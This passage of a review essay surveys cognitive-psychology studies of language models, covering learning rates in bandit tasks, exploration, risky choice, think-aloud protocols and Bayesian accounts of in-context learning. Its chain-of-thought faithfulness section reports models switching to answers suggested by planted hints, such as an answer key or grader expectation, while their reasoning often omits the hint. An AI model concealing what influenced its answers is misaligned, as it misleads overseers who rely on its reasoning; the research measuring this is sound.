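In the second experiment, the prompt also showed what the other machine would have paid. Claude again learned more from good outcomes for the machine it had chosen, but it learned more from bad outcomes for the machine it had passed over. In both cases, it learned more from outcomes that made its choice look right, which is a form of confirmation bias. In the third experiment, some lines of the prompt described plays by "someone else". Claude learned from these too, but a single learning rate for good and bad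 outcomes best explained how it did so. For its own plays, the rates were still unequal, at 0.35 for good outcomes and 0.08 for bad ones. People had shown both patterns as well.

Claude's regret was close to people's in the first two experiments, but learners with quite different learning rates can have similar regret, so accuracy could not have revealed any of this. Together, the three experiments also rule out a general tendency to give extra weight to good news, because Claude would then have done so for the unchosen machine and for the other player's wins.

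However, a simple habit could produce the same pattern. A player who tends to repeat the last choice whatever happens will often stay after a loss, which will appear in the fitted equations as a low learning rate for losses. Staying when the other machine would have won will look like ignoring evidence in that machine's favor. Somebody else's plays don't trigger the habit, so the player will seem to learn equally from that person's wins and losses. GPT-3 had a habit of this kind in the horizon task, and the equations fitted to Claude had no term for it. Schubert and colleagues accept that some other process might explain the learning rates, though they note that experiments on people haven't yet supported the rival explanations.

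They also asked whether the asymmetry is a flaw. They trained small neural networks to earn as much as possible in many randomly generated casinos, then fixed the weights and let the networks learn new casinos from context. These networks beat both Claude and people and showed all three patterns. Optimistic updating may therefore be a good strategy here. A machine that wins 75% of the time still loses a quarter of the time, and a player gains nothing by abandoning it after each loss.

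People and models can also produce similar averages through different processes, as *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (Horowitz and Plonsky, 2025) shows for repeated choices. Both gave too little weight to rare events, the models because they relied heavily on recent outcomes. An event with a 10% chance is missing from the last five outcomes 59% of the time, so a player who looks back only that far will usually ignore it. People responded in more complicated ways. For instance, a surprising outcome made them more likely to change their choice, but the models showed no sign of this.

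### Many tasks, and many casinos in one prompt

Results from one model on one task are a narrow basis for conclusions about language models in general, so *CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) tested 35 models, many of them variants of Llama 2, on seven tasks. Each task gives a performance score and at least one measure of the model's behavior, and there are ten behavioral measures in all.

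Several of the earlier findings also held for the better-known models. Nearly all of these models beat people on the horizon task while exploring less than people do, and nearly all learned more from wins than from losses. In another task, the player earns money by pumping up a balloon but has to stop before it bursts. Models tended either to take no risks or to pump until they lost everything. Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters and its chat version got the same score, one by taking no risks and the other by pumping until it lost everything.

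Larger models scored higher and planned more in the two-step task. Training on human feedback brought models about 12% closer to people on the ten measures combined. In five models, asking for step-by-step reasoning increased planning by 65%, and asking them to step back and identify the principles involved increased it by 119%.

These tests started over with each problem, whereas people in a laboratory usually play many games in a row and get better at them. *Meta-in-context learning in large language models* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2023) put five casinos into one prompt, one after another, with ten plays in each. GPT-3 did better in the later casinos, although every casino had new machines. By the fifth, it did about as well as a program that always picks the machine with the best average so far.

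GPT-3 improved partly because its experience in earlier casinos changed what it expected from later ones. Before the first casino, the researchers asked it how much a machine would pay, and its answers averaged 545 points and varied very widely. By the end, they averaged 6.5, with a standard deviation of 4.4. The true average was 0, but GPT-3 tended to choose the better machines, so the payouts in its prompt were probably higher on average.

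GPT-3 also became greedier, choosing the apparently better machine more consistently. It avoided uncertain machines throughout, though slightly less in later casinos. In a separate test with straight-line functions, it at first expected lines to slope upwards, but after two downward-sloping examples it expected the next line to slope down.

### What reasoning changes about exploration

A habit of repeating choices is easier to separate from exploration if the equations include a term for each. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, replaced V in the softmax rule with this score:

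score = value + φ × uncertainty + ρ × (1 if it was the last choice, otherwise 0)

A positive φ means directed exploration, and a positive ρ means a habit of repeating choices. The learning rate is no longer a fixed number. It depends on how uncertain the player is about the machine:

rate = uncertainty² ÷ (uncertainty² + noise²)

In the simpler task, uncertainty² starts at 100 and noise² is 10, so an ideal learner uses a learning rate of 0.91 after the first play of a machine, 0.48 after the second and 0.32 after the third.

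That task had two machines with stable average payouts and lasted ten rounds. The harder task had four machines whose averages drifted over 300 rounds, so players became uncertain again about machines they hadn't tried recently. Suppose one machine has a value of 60 and an uncertainty of 2, and another has a value of 58 and an uncertainty of 6. With β at 0.17 and no bonus for uncertainty, a player picks the second machine 42% of the time. The human data gave a weight on that bonus, φ, of about 0.9, which raises this to 57%.

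With stable payouts, thinking made the models more like people. Asking GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 to think aloud increased their directed exploration and reduced their random exploration. More built-in reasoning did the same for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which came close to the human level, and for o3-mini, which exceeded it. With drifting payouts, more thinking generally had the same effects, but no model explored uncertain machines effectively. The models tended to settle on one machine in the first 50 rounds, as if payouts were fixed, and were slow to detect that it had got worse.

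People had the lowest regret in the drifting task. With thinking, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 came close to human performance and did better than standard algorithms designed for machines with stable payouts. As in the horizon task, a good score doesn't show that a model explores. Changing the temperature setting made no systematic difference, so token sampling alone doesn't explain the models' lack of directed exploration.

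Guiomar and colleagues found a related imbalance in the four-button game, where extended reasoning improved conclusions much more than choices of which button to press. To find out what had changed, they fitted a model in which one parameter describes memory. A forgetful player with a setting of 0.5 gives evidence from four rounds ago only 14% of the weight of the latest evidence. A stubborn player gives the earliest evidence the most weight. Another parameter describes how firmly the final answer follows from the remembered evidence.

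Extended reasoning moved models towards even-handed memory, made their answers follow the evidence more closely, and made them less likely to repeat a button press out of habit. Without extended reasoning, the button GPT-5 pressed was on average barely more likely than chance to be the biased one, given the evidence so far, and its final answer after 15 presses had a 52% probability of being right. With extended reasoning, the average probability of pressing the biased button rose to 61%, and the probability that the final answer was right rose to 80%.

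The best move in this game is to press the available button that is most likely to be the biased one. Models with extended reasoning followed this rule less closely than people did, especially when their first choice was unavailable. They had enough time to think, and the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b wrote more reasoning about its presses than about its final answer.

### Risky choices after reasoning training

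*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) is the most detailed recent comparison of how models and people choose between gambles. It tested 20 models and 360 people, using three basic pairs of gambles and varying the order of the options, whether the payoffs were gains or losses, and whether the prompt asked for an explanation. Some prompts stated the odds, while others listed 20 or 100 past payouts from which the player had to estimate them.

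The leading models fell into two groups. The choices of three reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, closely matched those of an expected-value calculator, with correlations of 0.86 to 1. For GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, the correlations were below 0.5. These four models often changed their choices when the options swapped places or when gains became losses. GPT-3 had shown a similar framing effect, but framing affected the people in this study much less than it affected these four models.

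Neither group closely resembled people. Of these seven models, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest correlation with the human choices, at 0.42. The correlation between people and the expected-value calculator was only 0.14, partly because the researchers picked gambles to bring out human departures from expected value.

When past payouts replaced the stated odds, all seven models' choices moved away from expected value, while people's choices moved closer to it. The change was small for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 and large for the models in the second group. Most of the smaller open-weight reasoning models also changed a great deal, so reasoning training doesn't guarantee that a model will choose well when it has to work out the odds.

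Ge and colleagues also fitted equations from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of risky choice, and their results show why fitted numbers should be read with caution. In these equations, a player values a payoff of x dollars at x raised to a power σ. One version of the equations gave a σ of 0.87 for people, which makes $100 worth about 1.8 times as much to them as $50. Another version fitted the same choices about equally well but gave a σ of 0.04, which makes $100 worth only 3% more than $50. The estimates differed because the second version could not separate a dislike of losses from inconsistent choices about losses. Both versions gave the same split between reasoning models and the rest.

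To find the source of the split, Ge and colleagues compared open-weight models that shared a starting point but differed in later training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct behaved like the conversational models, while the version trained for mathematics behaved like the reasoning models when the prompt stated the odds. Qwen3-30B and Olmo-3-7B showed the same contrast. The researchers conclude that training for mathematical reasoning is a key cause. They suspect that its first stage, in which the model learns to imitate worked examples, matters most, because the later stages had no consistent effect.

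The reasoning versions also tend to write out more working before they answer, so the training may matter mainly because it gets the model to calculate. But asking for calculations isn't enough. Most conversational models came closer to expected value when the prompt asked for a one-sentence explanation, and asking for a mathematical one often undid part of the gain.

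## Think-aloud protocols and the written reasoning of models

Asking for an explanation of a choice can change the choice, as it did when conversational models chose between gambles. Psychologists had already faced this problem with people, and their best solution was the think-aloud protocol, a record of what a person says while solving a problem. Models now write out reasoning that looks much like such a protocol, but it may not be as trustworthy.

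### Which reports count as data

In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson showed that people who explained their own behaviour were no better than outside observers at identifying what had influenced it. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that such studies had asked people for information they never had. In their theory, working memory holds the few things a person is attending to, perhaps four, and people can say these aloud with little extra effort. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in their head will at some point hold 315, the product of 7 and 45, in working memory and can report it. Someone adding 3 and 4 retrieves the answer directly from long-term memory, so there is no intermediate step to report. Well-practised skills leave few steps to report for the same reason.

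A person who never attended to why they did something has to work out a plausible answer when asked. Leading questions cause a similar problem, because a person asked whether they used a certain subgoal can say yes without remembering anything about it. An unprompted mention of the subgoal while they are working is much better evidence.

The theory predicts that thinking aloud may slow people down but won't change the course of their thinking, whereas explaining will. In *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life* (1998), Ericsson and Simon reviewed later experiments and concluded that they supported both predictions. Explaining often changed performance, mostly for the better. They recommend a warm-up exercise such as multiplying 24 by 36. A good protocol for this exercise consists of fragments like "carry the 2" and "one forty four". Full, tidy sentences suggest that the speaker is addressing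 a listener. Even a good protocol is incomplete, because people don't say everything they think.

### From a transcript to a search

Researchers usually analyse a protocol by treating problem solving as a search. The person starts with some knowledge, applies an operation to get more, and backtracks when an approach fails. Waterman and Newell (1971), in *Protocol Analysis as a Task for Artificial Intelligence*, describe the procedure for puzzles in which letters stand for digits. A coder cuts the transcript into short segments, identifies what the person knows at each point, and links these states by the operations that produced them. Waterman and Newell were already writing a program to do this because coding by hand took so long.

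In the Game of 24, the player has to combine four numbers into 24 by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing, using each number once. Here is an invented transcript for the numbers 2, 4, 8 and 9:

| What the player says | Coded step | Numbers available |
|---|---|---|
| "Nine plus eight, seventeen" | 9 + 8 = 17 | 2, 4, 17 |
| "plus four, twenty-one" | 17 + 4 = 21 | 2, 21 |
| "twenty-three. No." | 21 + 2 = 23 | 23 |
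| "Eight times three would do it" | subgoal, working back from 24 | 3, 8 (wanted) |
| "Nine minus four is five" | return to start, 9 − 4 = 5 | 2, 5, 8 |
| "minus two, three" | 5 − 2 = 3 | 3, 8 |
| "times eight" | 3 × 8 = 24 | 24 |

The player's written answer, 8 × (9 − 4 − 2), would show only the last three steps. The transcript also shows a failed attempt to add everything up and a switch to working backwards. But a remark like "there has to be some multiplication here" would not fit this scheme, because it is neither an operation nor a definite subgoal.

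### Language models as coders of human speech

In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 640 people think aloud while playing ten Game of 24 problems, with three minutes for each. After discarding recordings with nothing relevant, they had 4,947 attempts from 541 people. A speech-recognition program transcribed the recordings, and a language model turned each transcript into a search graph like the one in the table. Another program checked the graph for mistakes, such as using a number that was no longer available, and sent it back for correction up to five times.

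To measure accuracy, two of the researchers coded 50 attempts by hand. They compared each pair of graphs by counting the changes needed to turn one into the other and dividing by the combined number of states and links. The graph of the invented transcript has seven states and seven links, so a coder who missed only the subgoal link would differ by 1/14, or 0.07. All seven language models tested agreed with the human coders significantly less than the two humans agreed with each other, but for the best three models, the range of disagreement overlapped considerably with the range between the humans. The human coders took more than eight hours on average to code the 50 attempts, and at that pace the whole dataset would take 816 hours. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which made the fewest errors, coded the whole dataset in under two hours for $74.

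The graphs suggest that some problems were hard partly because many players didn't try division. Players solved only 20% of problems that required division, compared with 59% of the others, and 47% of those who failed a division problem never tried dividing, though some may have considered it without saying so. Subgoals appeared in just 9% of attempts. People who set one subgoal succeeded 65% of the time, compared with 53% for those who set none, but this difference was weaker or not significant when either of two other models did the coding, so it needs checking by hand.

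The study also tested whether thinking aloud changes performance. A control group of 60 people who played without being told to speak solved 53% of their problems, while the people thinking aloud solved 49% of the same ones. The difference was not quite statistically significant. Thinking aloud made people about seven seconds slower, but the same problems were easy or hard for both groups. This is roughly what Ericsson and Simon predicted, although thinking aloud may slightly reduce accuracy.

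### Predicting choices from speech

Transcripts can also help a model predict what a person will do. Xie, Xiong and Wilson (2024), in *Evaluating Predictive Performance and Learning Efficiency of Large Language Models*, recorded 72 students who spoke their thoughts before each of 19 choices between gambles. GPT-4 predicted 83.0% of the choices when it had both the gamble and the transcript, and 51.1% when it had only the gamble. It also did better than prospect theory and neural networks, but those had no transcripts.

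A student who says "I'll take the second one" has already given the answer away, and the researchers don't describe removing such statements. Many transcripts must have lacked something needed to predict the answer, at least in their larger experiment with 468 people, since a fine-tuned Llama 2 reached only 69.4% there even with the transcripts. Still, a high score could come either from reading announced decisions or from following a line of thought. The same question applies to *Rethinking Think-Aloud in the Age of Language Models*, a later study by the same group with 44,038 transcripts, which again found better predictions than those of the classic models.

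In *Large language models accurately identify decision reasons in verbal reports*, the reasons that a model found in people's written reports matched the choices those people made in 95% of trials. By Ericsson and Simon's standard, this is weaker evidence about thinking than it looks, because people can make up a reason that fits a choice they have already made.

A more ambitious use of transcripts is to guide the search for cognitive models. Different equations often fit the same choices about equally well, as the two versions of prospect theory did for gambles. In *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior* (May 2026), Xie, Jagadish and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B to write candidate models as short programs and then try to improve on the one that predicted best. They ran this search separately for each of 72 people, once with only the person's choices and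 once with the transcripts as well. They scored the programs on ten choices left out of the prompt.

The best program fitted these choices better with transcripts for 59.7% of people, and the average improvement was statistically significant. The transcripts led to a different family of model for 69.4% of people. The most common change was from programs that compute the difference between two options' values to programs that first combine the payoffs and probabilities within each option.

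The improvement in fit is easier to interpret than the change of family. The researchers repeated each search ten times and kept the best result, but they don't report how often two sets of searches without transcripts would have picked different families for the same person. Randomness in the search could therefore account for part of the 69.4%. Some programs in different families may also be the same model written in two ways. With two options, applying softmax to the values gives the same probabilities as applying a logistic function to their difference.

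### Reading a model's reasoning as a protocol

A chain of thought is in one respect a more direct record than human speech, because the model reads its own text as it writes and can use an intermediate result in the next step. If a model multiplying 17 by 45 writes 315 and then 450, it can add them to get 765. Researchers can't edit a person's working memory, but they can test whether the model uses these numbers by changing 315 to 325 in the text and letting it continue. If the answer becomes 775, the model was computing with the text, and if it stays at 765, the model got the answer some other way.

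Experiments that alter a model's written reasoning show that it often affects the answer, but not always. Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut short the reasoning of Claude models or inserted mistakes into it, and found that the effect on the answer varied a lot between tasks. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes planting whole thoughts in the reasoning, such as a decision to leave out Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name. The planted thoughts influenced the models' answers, but the models tended not to disclose this.

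The main argument against reading a chain of thought as a think-aloud protocol is that the model can also use information outside it. Ericsson and Simon could assume that whatever people deliberately work with passes through a small working memory. A language model has access to the whole prompt every time it produces a token, so a sentence in the prompt can influence the final answer without appearing in the reasoning. Training a model to get answers right also doesn't specifically reward it for writing down everything that affected them. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it mentions what influenced the answer.

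### A hint that changes the answer

In the standard test of faithfulness, a researcher gives a model the same multiple-choice question with and without a hint. If the model switches to the answer the hint suggests, the researcher checks whether it acknowledges the hint in its reasoning. In a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

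Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a larger version with 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 questions. Each hint pointed to a wrong answer that Young had picked at random. One said that a Stanford professor believed it, for example, and another said that the model itself had chosen it in an earlier conversation. The measure is:

faithfulness rate = switches where the reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all switches to the hinted answer

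The five written hints produced 10,276 switches. Young checked the reasoning in two ways. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the second, a program looked for words associated with the hint and passed the remaining cases to a panel of three other models.

| Hint | Switches | Acknowledged (Claude) | Acknowledged (keywords and panel) |
|---|---|---|---|
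| The model chose this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes it | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists it as correct | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got it from the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Overall, Claude counted 69.7% of the switches as acknowledged, while the other method counted 82.6%. Claude's figures for individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters a model used for each token explained almost none of this variation.

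The two methods' results differ most for the professor hint, probably because the methods measure different things. Suppose a model writes that a professor favours C, then argues for C on other grounds. The keyword search counts this reasoning as faithful because it mentions the hint, even though the model never writes that it relied on it. A mention is enough to alert somebody looking for suspicious influences, but a psychologist who wants to know how the model reached C needs the model to acknowledge relying on the hint.

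Young measured a faithfulness rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, nearly twice the 39% that Chen's group had found. Young used more explicit hints and looser judging criteria, and the company serving the model may have updated it. The difference is a good reason not to quote any one percentage as a model's faithfulness.

Some switches may also have had nothing to do with the hint, in which case there was no influence for the reasoning to mention. Young asked each question only once without a hint, and models can change their answers to hard questions for trivial reasons. In a sixth condition, Young added no text and only moved the wrong answer to position A, which produced 186 switches. If ordinary variation caused about as many under the other hints, it would account for more than a quarter of the 650 switches in the table's first row.

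Repeated sampling helps separate the effect of a hint from chance variation in a model's answers. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) describes an experiment in which three small reasoning models answer each question 200 to 500 times, both with and without hints. If a model chooses C 30% of the time without a hint and 60% with one, about half of its C answers with the hint would probably have occurred anyway. The experimenter can compare the change in the answers with the written reasoning, instead of attributing every switch to the hint.

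A reasoning model's final answer is even less complete than its chain of thought. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had changed a model's answer. In 55.4% of them, the chain of thought mentioned the hint but the final answer did not, and in 11.8% neither mentioned it. The difference between chain of thought and final answer resembles Ericsson and Simon's distinction between thinking aloud and speaking to a listener. The omission is not necessarily concealment, since a short final answer leaves out most of the reasoning.

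Given these results, a model's written statement that it is following the professor is fairly good evidence that the professor influenced its answer, especially if editing the statement changes the answer. If the reasoning doesn't mention the professor, that is poor evidence that the professor had no influence. GPT-4's stated reasons in property induction, such as its remark that an orangutan strengthens the case about bees, are therefore useful as hypotheses about its choices, but nobody tested them by changing the text.

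### When writing out the reasoning does harm

Thinking in words makes people worse at some tasks. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a chain of thought also makes models worse at six of these tasks.

The clearest case is learning an artificial grammar. The experimenter draws a diagram of points joined by lettered arrows, and every path through it spells a "word". A simple grammar might produce TXV, TSXV and TSSXV but never TPXV. After seeing enough examples, people can often recognise new words without being able to state the rule, and in some experiments they do worse if told to put the rule into words. Liu and colleagues generated 100 grammars. For each question, the model saw 15 words from one grammar and had to decide whether another word belonged to it. Each wrong word differed from a real one by a single letter.

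| Model | Direct answer | With chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5% | 64.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7% | 62.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.9% | 57.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0% | 62.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9% | 67.7% |

Guessing would give 50%, so GPT-4o lost well over half of its advantage over chance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only one of eight models whose accuracy didn't fall. The paper's abstract gives a larger drop of 36.3 points, but that figure compares GPT-4o answering directly with o1-preview, a different model whose reasoning the researchers couldn't switch off. GPT-4o's own 23.1-point drop is better evidence of how reasoning affects accuracy.

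A chain of thought is also hard to treat as a think-aloud protocol, because writing it can change how well the model performs. Thinking aloud changed people's success rate in the Game of 24 by about four percentage points, but writing out its reasoning about grammars lowered GPT-4o's accuracy so much that the text can't be a record of how it answers without writing. At best, the text describes the less accurate procedure the model follows when it writes.

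In the second task, the model saw a face and had to pick out the same person from five pictures. People do worse at this after describing the face in words. All six models tested scored lower with a chain of thought, although the drop was not statistically significant for one of them. GPT-4o's score fell from 64.0% to 51.2%.

In the third task, models had to learn labels for ten vehicles, with feedback after each guess. One feature predicted the label for eight of the ten, while the licence plate identified every vehicle. GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 passes through the list to learn all the labels when it answered directly, and 12.5 when it reasoned first. With reasoning, it got stuck at about eight out of ten, as if it kept applying the general rule and never learned the exceptions. People who have to explain the labels make the same mistake. Strong instructions to match licence plates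 removed the disadvantage, so reasoning had hurt because the models reasoned about the wrong feature.

The parallel with people failed in the other three tasks:

- People who try to explain how two contradictory statements could both be true become worse at noticing the contradiction. Reasoning raised GPT-4o's accuracy on one set of such statements from 53.2% to 93.9%, though Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro lost about four to eight points on the sets taken from existing datasets.
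- People judge how far they can tilt a glass of water better by imagining the movement than by reasoning about it. For the models, reasoning made no significant difference, and most were not far above chance either way.
- People choose worse apartments when they deliberate over too many facts to remember. Reasoning mostly helped the models, and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 81% to 95% when the best apartment was clearly better. Llama 3.1 70B did much worse, but largely because it often failed to give an answer.

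Liu and colleagues attribute these exceptions to differences in the experience and memory of people and models. Models were trained on a lot of logic, have no experience of tilting a glass, and can keep every fact about an apartment in the prompt. This is plausible, but the researchers also had to alter the tasks for the models, and they accept that the alterations could have removed the effect. The memory explanation would be easy to test by limiting how many facts a model can keep when it chooses an apartment.

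They also checked whether human failures are a good guide to where reasoning will hurt models. They drew 100,000 random samples of 50 results from an earlier collection of 378 comparisons between direct answers and chain-of-thought reasoning. No sample had as large an average drop in performance as their own 50 results. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the test overstates how unlikely, because their 50 results came from only six tasks and many of them were bound to rise or fall together.

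Later evidence on reasoning models is mixed. In *Implicit In-Context Learning* (2025), GPT-4o scored slightly higher than the reasoning model o3-mini on questions about two artificial grammars, but the difference was not significant. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tests newer models with and without reasoning on tasks about the letters in a string. Reasoning made Qwen3.6-27B worse at a palindrome test and made almost no difference to Gemma4-31B. Reasoning can also help with one part of a task while harming another. On Wason's number task, it raised the Qwen3 models' success rate but lowered the share of their tests that could contradict their guesses.

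The length of the reasoning also seems to affect accuracy. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews studies in which accuracy rose and then fell as the reasoning got longer. This pattern is hard to interpret because a model may write more when a question is difficult. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) offers better evidence from questions about what other people believe. Longer reasoning again went with wrong answers, and limiting its length reduced the errors. The models had often been searching the answer options for one they could justify, and they did better when they had to work out an answer before matching it to the options.

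## Which learning procedures explain the behaviour

A model's written reasoning is an unreliable guide to how it reached an answer, so researchers also compare its answers with those of learning procedures they can specify exactly. They mostly use three. A Bayesian learner infers which training task the prompt resembles, so its answers depend on how common each task was in training. An example-based learner gives the answer paired with the most similar cases in the prompt, so irrelevant details affect its answers. A rule-based learner finds a short rule that fits the cases and ignores every detail the rule leaves out.

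### An item that separates rules from examples

Suppose a prompt labels three objects with invented words and then asks about a blue circle:

| Object | Label | What it shares with a blue circle |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle | dax | Shape |
| Red square | dax | Nothing |
| Blue square | wug | Colour |

A rule-based learner labels the blue circle "wug" because colour alone separates the two labels. An example-based learner chooses each label about half the time because the blue circle is equally similar to the red circle and the blue square.

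A Bayesian learner could give either answer. "Wug" might mean "blue" or "blue and square". Both hypotheses predict all three labels perfectly, so the examples don't change their relative probabilities. If training made the first hypothesis four times as probable as the second, the learner will answer "wug" 80% of the time. So although the item distinguishes rule-based from example-based generalisation, testing the Bayesian account requires a different kind of prediction.

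In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights* (2022), Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues first trained small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) from scratch on artificial two-feature items with this structure. The networks always followed the rule when they had learned the labels during training. When the labels were only in the prompt, the networks chose the two labels equally often. The prompt also contained a third label, so the even split between those two showed that the networks weren't just guessing.

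The researchers then tested a language model with 70 billion parameters on a version of the task that used colour words, shape words and nonsense labels. The model was already biased towards colour, so they compared its answers with those in a control condition where both features predicted the label equally well. It followed the predictive feature more often than in the control, whether that feature was colour or shape, so its in-context learning was partly rule-based. A model with 7 billion parameters was less rule-based, and one with 1 billion behaved almost exactly like an example-based learner.

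Training the small networks on sequences that required a rule had this effect, but making them larger did not. Chan and colleagues therefore suspect that language contains a lot of rule-like structure, which only larger models pick up. The language models in this study date from 2022 or earlier, so they predate most of the instruction tuning and reasoning training that current models receive.

### Recognising a familiar task

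Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the fact that a document usually sticks to one subject and format. To predict the next word well, a model has to work out what kind of document it is reading. They call this hidden property a concept, and propose that a model treats a prompt in the same way:

P(answer | prompt) = sum over concepts of P(answer | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt)

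In their example, the prompt is "Albert Einstein was German. Mahatma Gandhi was Indian. Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability, although "a physicist" would also be true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of biographies give a nationality at this point and 80% give an occupation. If "German" is ten times as probable in the nationality biographies as in the others, one example raises the probability that the prompt follows the nationality pattern from 20% to 71%. A second, equally strong example raises it to 96%.

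Prompts don't look like training text, which makes the concept harder to infer. A biography of Einstein doesn't normally move on to Gandhi, so a prompt that does is improbable under every concept. Xie and colleagues prove that the learner still reaches the best possible accuracy as the number of examples grows, provided that each example adds more information about the concept than the unnatural transitions between examples remove. The proof assumes that the model has learned the training distribution perfectly and that the prompt's concept appeared in the training data.

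They also trained small networks on an artificial language built from such concepts. The networks learned from context, and did better with more examples and with longer ones. The concepts in the training data were crucial for this. However, larger networks learned better from context even when they predicted the training text no better than smaller ones, which the theory doesn't explain.

### Learning from one's own guesses

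A more general test of the Bayesian account doesn't require knowing which tasks were in the training data. Suppose a coin has landed heads twice and tails once. A Bayesian learner who began by treating every bias as equally likely gives heads a probability of (2 + 1) ÷ (3 + 2), or 60%. Now let the learner imagine the next flip. An imagined head would raise the prediction to 4/6, and an imagined tail would lower it to 3/6. The learner expects to imagine a head 60% of the time, so the average prediction afterwards is:

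0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.6

The average predicted chance of heads stays at 60% however many flips the learner imagines, as it should, because imagined flips provide no information about the coin. Statisticians call this the martingale property. If the learner instead moved to 80% after an imagined head and 50% after an imagined tail, its average would be 68%, so it would have become more confident of heads without seeing any new flips.

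In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) applied this test to Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and several GPT models. They gave each model a list of random results, had it continue the list many times, and checked whether the continuations drifted further than those of a Bayesian program.

With 50 coin flips in the prompt, most models stayed within the expected range when they generated 25 more, though GPT-4 was the main exception. They went outside it more often when they generated 100 more. With 100 numbers drawn from a bell curve in the prompt, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, even when generating just 50 more. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed when the list described patients' symptoms and diseases in words.

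Falck and colleagues also measured how fast the models became more certain as the prompt grew. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 gained certainty more slowly than the Bayesian program. Mistral and the largest GPT-3, which also did best on the coin test, came closer to its rate. The researchers conclude that their results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian.

Part of the drift over long continuations could come from occasional lapses. If a model has a 1% chance of a lapse at each step, the chance of at least one is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100. Falck and colleagues accept this, so they concentrated on short continuations and removed outliers. The failures on the bell-curve numbers are harder to explain this way.

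The test also applies only to a learner who believes that the order of the results doesn't matter. Someone who thought that a coin's bias tends to return to 50% would give later flips different odds from the next one, so their predictions could drift even if they followed Bayes' rule exactly. The order was irrelevant in the data that Falck's group generated, but the models had to infer this, and order matters in most text. Passing the test also proves little, because a learner who always answered 50% would pass. So the results count against a simple version of the Bayesian account, in which a model treats a list of coin flips as a statistician would.

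### Departures that limited resources can explain

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* that whether in-context learning is Bayesian depends on what one assumes about the learner. They trained small transformers from scratch on three kinds of task, including predicting the colour of balls drawn from urns. They compared each network with a memorising Bayesian learner, which assumes that the urn in the prompt is one of the training urns, and a generalising one, which assumes that the urn could contain any mixture of colours.

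Suppose there are two training urns, one 90% red and the other 10% red, and the prompt shows red, red, green. The first urn is nine times as likely as the second to have produced these draws. The memorising learner therefore gives red a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. The generalising learner gives red 60%, as with the coin.

Networks trained on few tasks behaved like the memorising learner, and those trained on many behaved like the generalising one. Networks trained on an intermediate number generalised at first, then switched to memorising as training went on. The early generalisation is puzzling because the memorising learner nearly always predicts the training data better, so minimising error alone would not explain it.

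Wurgaft and colleagues explain the switch by assuming that networks prefer simple solutions and give them up slowly. A generalising learner needs only a short formula, while a memorising one has to store every urn. They express the balance between the two as:

log odds of memorising = γ × N^(1−α) × (advantage in fit) − (extra complexity)

N is the amount of training, α makes the evidence count for less as training continues, and β sets how heavily complexity counts. The researchers estimated complexity by compressing the code and data that each learner needs. The odds determine a weight w, and the network's prediction should be w times the memorising prediction plus (1 − w) times the generalising one.

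This formula, with only α, β and γ fitted in each setting, explained on average 97% of the variation in the networks' predictions on a regression task and matched 92% of their answers on a classification task. Wider networks memorised more, as if they had a smaller penalty for complexity. On this view, a network that generalises when memorising would score better is still behaving rationally, given its limits.

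The paper does not repeat the martingale test, but its mixture can fail that test even though each of the two learners would pass alone. With equal weights, the mixed prediction after red, red, green is 71%. Imagining a red ball next changes the two learners' predictions to 89% and 67%, which average 78%, and imagining a green ball changes both to 50%. The average prediction is therefore 0.71 × 0.78 + 0.29 × 0.50, or about 70%, which is a drift of more than a point. This happens because training fixes the weights, whereas a fully Bayesian learner would adjust them as the prompt grew. Drift is therefore compatible with a model that combines Bayesian strategies. It is unknown whether GPT-4's drift arose this way, since the networks here were tiny and were trained only on these tasks.

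### Which functions a model expects

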